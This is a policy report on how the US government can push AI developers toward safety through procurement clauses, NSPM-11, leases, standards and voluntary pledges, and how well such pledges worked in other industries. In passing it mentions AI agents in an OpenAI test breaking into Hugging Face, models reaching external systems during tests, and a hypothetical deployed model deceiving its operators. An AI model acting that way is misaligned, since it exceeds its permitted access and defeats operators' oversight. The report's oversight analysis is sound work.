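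The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has gone further with an AI clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can run automated tests of the model, including for safety, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

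These terms would help an agency notice that a product had become less safe, but they do not appear to set a minimum level of safety. A developer could weaken its filter against biological misuse for every customer and still meet the notice requirement by reporting the change within the week. The clause is mostly about protecting government data.

National security agencies have their own policy, which Trump set out on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The AI they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term:

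- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use.
- A steerable system lets people shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives.
- A controllable system lets people monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary.

Of all the federal purchasing terms, these come closest to addressing the risk of losing control of an AI system. They also carry a strong remedy. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Waivers can last up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts the Biden administration's voluntary testing through NIST with NSPM-11, which brings testing in-house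 and makes assurance a contract term.

But the definitions contain no thresholds, so a model that often suspects it is being tested might pass one agency's tests for controllability and fail another's. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to draft standardized testing methods and baseline security practices, but let them keep some of the testing methods unpublished. It also dropped its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

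Another part of NSPM-11 could make some accidents harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Military units have good reason to want this, but a developer that discovered a deployed model was deceiving its operators would need the government's approval to shut it down.

### How much leverage contracts provide

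In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over two years, each company would get $100 million a year. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, so $100 million would be about 0.2 percent of it.

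Other federal sales were worth even less at first. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer Claude, its AI model, to all three branches of government for $1. Agencies also pay for models indirectly, through cloud providers and defense contractors, and public figures omit some of this spending. Even if OpenAI's federal sales were five times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract, they would be only 1 percent of its revenue.

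A costly safety term could easily outweigh a contract's financial value. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by $2.5 billion a year, and a contract required two more weeks of testing before any public release. The delay would cost the developer about $96 million in sales, almost as much as the Pentagon agreement is worth in a year. The developer would have little financial reason to accept that term, but would be much more willing to accept one that cost $5 million, such as an outside security audit.

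The government's leverage is somewhat greater than the revenue from federal contracts indicates, because federal approval can reassure other customers. Defense contractors also build products on AI models, and they may drop a supplier that the government has rejected. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Those sums reflect a public blacklisting, though, and a company that declined a contract over its safety terms would probably lose far less.

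### What a clause leaves out

A procurement condition may bind only the product the government buys. GSA's clause, for example, does not normally apply to AI a contractor uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a clause limited to products sold to agencies would not have covered them.

Developers can also make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security users. The commercial model's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's only record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. A developer could likewise add a safeguard to its government version and leave the public one unchanged.

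The conditions do not apply to developers that do not sell to the government. Suppose the companies that do sell to it account for 80 percent of total risk, and a quarter of their risk comes from products that a clause covers. Even a clause that worked perfectly would remove only 20 percent of total risk.

Agencies sometimes write conditions about a company's general conduct instead. In 2026, Trump ordered agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in what the order calls racially discriminatory diversity activities. GSA then added a clause to its contracting terms, and a company that breaks it risks suspension or debarment. A similar clause for AI could require a contractor to protect the weights of every frontier model it trains, including those it never sells. It would cover much more of the risk, but more companies would refuse it and courts would be more likely to block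 it.

### The link to economy and efficiency

Presidents usually base broad contracting conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld President Jimmy Carter's order requiring large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else. The court found that the order was linked closely enough to the law's purpose because lower prices would save the government money.

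Courts were less receptive in the contractor vaccine cases. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to require Covid-19 vaccination for many contractors' employees, arguing that fewer sick workers would make contracts cheaper and more efficient. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement. In *Kentucky v. Biden*, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that the president's power to make government purchasing efficient did not extend to the health of contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but later vacated its decision because he had ended the requirement. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

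A clause requiring that a model resist hijacking would probably satisfy all of these courts, because an agency that buys a model open to hijacking has wasted its money. A clause about models that no agency buys would be harder to defend. The government could argue that thieves might use stolen weights to attack federal computers, but some judges might find that link as weak as the one between vaccination and efficient contracts. Congress could remove the doubt by authorizing such terms in a statute.

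*Executive Order 12866* covers procurement regulations, so AI safety terms in those regulations may need the same analysis as a mandate. GSA has not yet completed formal rulemaking for its clause. It released the March 2026 draft through a comment process for updating existing contracts instead of the usual procedure for regulations, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*. It then issued the final text as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that contracting officers could use immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow.

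A company that refuses such a clause can lose business it already has. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that, under an earlier plan for adding the clause, companies with existing GSA contracts would have had 60 days to accept it or risk losing those contracts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. Both bans were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce directly, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a particular use.

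In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Anthropic refused on February 26.

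The next day, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the Yale Journal on Regulation observed, but it chose a rarely used security law.

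The Pentagon relied on two such laws, which led to separate court cases with opposite results. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Hegseth had violated this law and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum suggesting that Claude could contain hidden backdoors. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating after the designation, and on March 4 a senior official had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

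The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under it. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government had already argued that the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), so the August ruling did not lift this one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

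Even the court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. A future administration could therefore buy only from companies that accept strict safety terms. The present one has used the same freedom to demand fewer restrictions. Its demands had some effect, because Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use before the talks failed. But the company refused the final demand despite facing losses far greater than the $200 million agreement, so a developer with firm objections may also refuse stricter safety terms.

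The two disputed limits had little to do with engineered pathogens or theft of model weights, and the dispute does not show that purchasing will generally make catastrophes more likely. But it means an analyst cannot assume that every contract term will reduce risk. Suppose procurement terms would prevent $60 million of expected losses a year under an administration that wanted strong safeguards, but add $40 million a year under one that wanted them removed. The terms would reduce losses on average only if the first kind of administration were more than 40 percent likely.

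### Federal land, loans and permits

Developers need sites and electricity for data centers, and offering these may give the government more leverage than its contracts do. If a data center would earn $2 billion a year and federal land let it open six months sooner, the lease could be worth up to $1 billion to the developer, ten times the yearly ceiling of a Pentagon agreement.

President Biden tried to use this leverage on January 14, 2025, in Executive Order 14141. He directed the Defense and Energy departments to each identify at least three federal sites that companies could lease for large AI data centers. Companies would have to pay for construction, meet security standards intended to protect advanced models, and arrange evaluations of the national security implications of models developed at the sites.

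Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the Energy Department had selected its sites. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, kept the offer of federal land and added loans, grants and faster permits for large data centers, but did not make model evaluations a condition. The Energy Department named four sites the next day. Because Biden's order was revoked so early, nobody knows how many developers would have accepted its terms, or whether the evaluations would have led to safer models.

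A signed lease might have outlasted the order, because a president can revoke an order in a day, while changing a long lease normally requires the tenant's agreement. If several developers had signed before July 2025, the security and evaluation terms could have remained binding under Trump, unless officials waived them or stopped enforcing them.

Like contract clauses, lease terms can miss much of the risk. A developer could train its most dangerous models on private land and use the federal site to serve customers. A loan to the company could come with terms that cover more of its work, but the richest developers can borrow elsewhere.

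Only some federal permits are optional. A developer can avoid needing a permit to cross federal land by choosing another route. But if it needs a federal permit wherever it builds, a safety term in that permit is a binding rule.

The government can also offer help with security. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and copying. The help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. It directly addresses the theft of model weights, and companies would struggle to buy some of it elsewhere. The memorandum does not require companies to accept safety testing in return, though an agency could propose that when negotiating a partnership.

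## Do voluntary AI standards and company pledges hold?

The government can also ask developers to take precautions without offering a contract, a site or a permit in return. It can support a technical standard, which describes how to do something well, such as testing a model for hacking ability, or it can ask companies to pledge to run such tests. A company can ignore a standard, and one that pledges to run tests without committing to a standard decides for itself what the tests involve.

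### How experts write a standard

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to OMB.

OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus standards body as one that is open to anyone with an interest, keeps a balance so that no single group dominates, follows fair procedures, hears appeals and decides by consensus. Consensus means general agreement, which can leave some members opposed.

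The act affects what an agency's rule contains. An agency that wanted to mandate tests of frontier models would first have to look for a consensus standard on how to run them. The act doesn't stop agencies from regulating, and it doesn't make companies follow any standard.

Guidelines that AI companies write among themselves would probably fail the balance test for consensus standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed in the September 2026 accord to meet regularly to establish safety standards. If they leave out researchers, customers and other outsiders, those standards will not get the preference that federal law gives to consensus standards.

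The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes about three years to produce a standard. A national member proposes it, experts draft it, a committee comments, and the members vote. To pass, a draft normally needs two-thirds of the participating members in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes against. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations should manage their AI systems. Auditors can certify that a company meets it, but the standard doesn't set a level of dangerous ability at which a developer should withhold a model.

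Three years is a long time to wait for an AI standard. A standard proposed in July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, would have been ready around July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

NIST can publish guidance faster because it doesn't need an international vote. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is a general method for finding, measuring and managing risks. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The guidance most relevant to catastrophic risk is a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models, which CAISI issued in July 2024 and revised in January 2025.

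In January 2026, the center released draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February it began an initiative on agent standards, covering matters such as how a computer system can tell which agent is acting and on whose behalf. All this guidance lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

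A bank or an agency can write a standard into its contracts, so a developer that ignores it loses the sale. Courts can also give a standard force. In a negligence suit, the judge or jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, and a well-known standard is evidence of what that involves. Following a standard isn't a complete defense, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did without them.

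Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks take account of national and international standards. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation and has substantially followed NIST's generative AI profile. A federal agency can also copy a standard into a regulation, which makes compliance with it mandatory.

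A voluntary standard has some value even if few developers adopt it at first, because an agency that later regulates can use the standard's test methods instead of inventing its own. But developers who expect a standard to become law have a reason to keep it weak while they help write it.

### The 2023 and 2024 pledges

Seven companies made the first set of pledges at the White House on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to:

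- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
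- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed that September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024. When President Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order in January 2025, he left the pledges alone.

The second set of pledges came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and dealt more directly with catastrophe. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised to assess their models' risks before deployment and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold.

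Each company chose its own thresholds and was supposed to publish them in a safety framework. As of November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. One of those three was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI tested in 2026.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Microsoft did not sign, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch that day, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026).

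Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
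2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The first layer is a response to events such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models reached external systems during tests.

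The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, so a cost-benefit comparison should include those in its baseline.

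At the signing, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

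The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how it divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate fixes, but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

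The accord contained no dates. On December 3, after meeting the task force, the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
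| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

In early December, none of these deadlines had passed. The wording is softest for the board committee, which the companies only "will aim" to convene, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could also meet every deadline without completing an audit, because no deadline covers the auditor's findings.

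The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or limit the audit to the controls most likely to pass. Avani Desai raises both possibilities in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) and proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but accountants who audit companies' finances face similar rules.

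### How well companies kept the 2023 pledges

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored every indicator. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

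| Company | Indicators met | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 |
| Palantir | 47% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Scale AI | 40% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
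| Adobe, Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The average score was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent if Palantir scored zero and 23 percent if it got full marks. The researchers give both scores for Palantir in different places. With zero, its total would fall to 37 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weights, while at least ten companies met none.

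Scores averaged 34 percent for reporting of flaws by outsiders and 35 percent for testing by internal and external experts. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with CAISI.

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The commitments also suited some signatories badly, since a few hardly develop models. Some high scores mean little for the same reason. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them.

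The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Suppose a precaution would prevent $100 million of expected losses, companies would have taken 70 percent of it anyway, and they keep their word on 60 percent of the rest. The pledge then adds $18 million in benefits, but an analyst who credited it with every kept promise would report $88 million.

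### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

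Those benchmarks are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores apply to what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has broken its promise. None scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The internal teams and board committees in the September 2026 accord would help fill that gap. But the accord has no common risk threshold, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company followed its own standards.

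Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, used every available version to trace 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions omitted or only vaguely mentioned 64 percent of the important changes, and omitted 30 percent entirely. Companies were unclear about 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

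Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and then reviewed about a third of the results individually. Nobody else coded the changes by hand, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. California and the EU both impose duties on companies that revise a framework, but Zhu points out that neither requires a list of what changed. A company can write the justification California requires without mentioning every promise it dropped.

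### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the industry's strictest pledges, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise that Anthropic will stop on its own.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argued that tests were still too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold. It had hoped governments would turn such policies into rules for everyone, but federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth. It also thought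 a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections without government help.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It would still consider a delay if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

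Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluator METR, saw an early draft and welcomed the greater openness, but also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. Without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that causes alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competition is also an argument against relying on pledges. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic withdrew its promise under those conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's weaker standards can lead others to accept more risk.

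Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still showed caution by delaying its next model's pretraining. But it chose the timing and length of the delay itself, and nobody outside the company could have required it.

### What gives a company reason to keep its word

Suppose keeping a pledge costs a company *C*. If the company breaks it, outsiders notice with probability *q*, and the company then loses *R* in sales, staff or political goodwill. A company that cares only about money keeps the pledge when *qR* is greater than *C*.

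Publicity works mainly by raising *q*, the chance that outsiders notice a broken pledge. If keeping the pledge costs the company $50 million (*C*) and being caught breaking it costs $100 million (*R*), the company keeps its word only if *q* is above 50 percent. If outsiders learned of only the 36 percent of changes that companies clearly disclose, the expected loss would be $36 million and the company would drop the pledge. Journalists can compare two versions of a framework themselves, which raises *q* for changes to the text. They have much more trouble finding out whether a company ran a promised test.

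Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked the comparison between versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found all five important changes marked. But Anthropic also openly dropped its promise to pause, so complete disclosure did not stop it from abandoning that pledge. Keeping the promise might have cost the company billions of dollars, far more than it stood to lose from bad publicity.

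Auditors can see things journalists can't, so they could raise *q* considerably if they were free to publish their findings. Under the accord, they report to the company's board committee, and the company can keep the results private. An audit may still lead to repairs, but customers and legislators can't react to failures that aren't disclosed.

*C* depends partly on rivals, because much of the cost of a precaution is business lost to competitors that skip it. The cost falls if they take it too. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). If matching pledges lowered the cost from $50 million to $20 million, both companies would keep them even at the 36 percent chance of discovery. The arrangement is fragile because if one company withdraws,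 the other's cost goes back up.

The threat of law raises *R*, since a company that breaks its pledge may prompt a stricter rule. That threat was fairly credible in 2023, when the White House was openly preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. It was weaker in September 2026. Trump promised on the day he signed the accord that he would "never stifle" AI's growth, which makes the line about later laws less of a warning, at least while he is president. His administration had shown in June that it could restrict a model within hours, but it did not tie that power to any pledge.

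SB 53 already gives some pledges a little legal force through fines of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. A fine of that size would not change the decision in the $50 million example. The risk of fines could also encourage lawyers to replace firm promises with vague ones, which are harder to violate.

The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, which may include companies that advertise safety practices they don't follow. Ferguson therefore has a legal tool for part of what his task force oversees. It would work best against a specific false statement, such as a claim that an independent firm had audited a model when none had.

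## How have voluntary programmes worked in other industries?

Governments have relied on company promises for decades in industries where the results are easier to measure than in AI. American chemical plants, for example, have reported their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. Researchers can use those reports to check whether companies in a voluntary programme cut their pollution faster than companies outside it.

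Comparing a programme's members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join, a problem economists call self-selection. A company that already plans to replace a dirty process has good reason to join and take the credit. Suppose members cut their pollution by 50 percent and non-members by 30 percent. The programme seems to have achieved a cut of 20 percentage points, but if members had planned to cut 45 percent anyway, it achieved only 5. Self-selection can also make a good programme look bad if companies with poor records join to improve their image.

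Researchers can correct for this by matching each member with a similar outsider, or by following the same plant before and after it joins. They can also use an "instrument", a factor that makes companies more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the result. None of these methods is perfect, and studies of the same programme sometimes reach opposite conclusions.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled none of them for falling short.

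In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that tracks changes within each company. Their study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

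Over the same ten years, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but improvement sped up only among companies outside Responsible Care. The industry total alone could therefore have led someone to credit the programme by mistake.

A later and even less favorable study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used instrumental variables to correct for self-selection and found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme.

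The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. But in the raw figures, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12.

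Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that came under federal limits on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those pollutants anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, but the cuts would not make an explosion less likely. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimated effect shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a fall of roughly 30 percent. The larger estimate also passes only a lenient test of significance.

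The difference between accidents and pollution makes economic sense. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and that closer attention from managers can do much to prevent them. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment and may earn the company nothing.

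From 2005, the association required outside certification, similar to the external audits in the September 2026 accord. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for over 60 percent of those releases and transfers in 1988. The EPA offered publicity and certificates but set no penalty for dropping out. It announced that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

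The EPA measured those cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so some of them came too early for the programme to have caused them. An international treaty to protect the ozone layer was also forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals. One study that left those two out found that participants' emissions rose because of the programme, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*

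Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell at these plants, but the study found no sign that the commitments were the reason. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used plant-level data but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

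The studies may disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. If companies that joined the programme told all their plants to cut emissions, a study that compared those plants only with each other would miss the effect.

### Seven programmes compared

Economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a set of studies of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The 33/50 programme had the largest estimated effect, at 28 percent. The other six dealt with energy or greenhouse gases, and their estimated effects ranged from zero to just under 10 percent, typically close to 5. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that such programmes probably reduce pollution by no more than 5 percent against a credible baseline.

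Some effects also faded. After two years, participants in Climate Wise, an EPA programme on industrial greenhouse gases, looked no different from similar non-participants. German cement makers kept their promise to save fuel, but they had already been improving at about the same rate for two decades.

Stronger incentives worked mostly by getting more companies to join. Denmark returned almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed efficiency agreements, and a company that broke its agreement had to repay the money. Energy use fell by 2 to 8 percent. Higher participation increases the overall effect. For example, if participants cut their emissions by 5 percent but produce 60 percent of the total, total emissions fall by 3 percent. If every company joined and made the same cut, total emissions would fall by 5 percent.

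Morgenstern and Pizer still see a use for voluntary programmes where a mandate would take years or lacks political support. They found no solid evidence that such programmes can produce the sharp improvement a government would want against a catastrophic risk.

### Automatic emergency braking

Carmakers kept a much more specific promise. In March 2016, 20 companies with over 99 percent of the American market agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars, according to IIHS (2016), an insurers' group that runs crash tests. The system brakes when it detects an imminent collision. IIHS brokered the deal with NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator.

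Under a voluntary pledge, each of 20 automakers had to fit automatic emergency brakes to at least 95 percent of its vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds in the production year ending August 31, 2023. All 20 did so, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). AI companies, by comparison, met about half of the indicators for their 2023 White House pledges.

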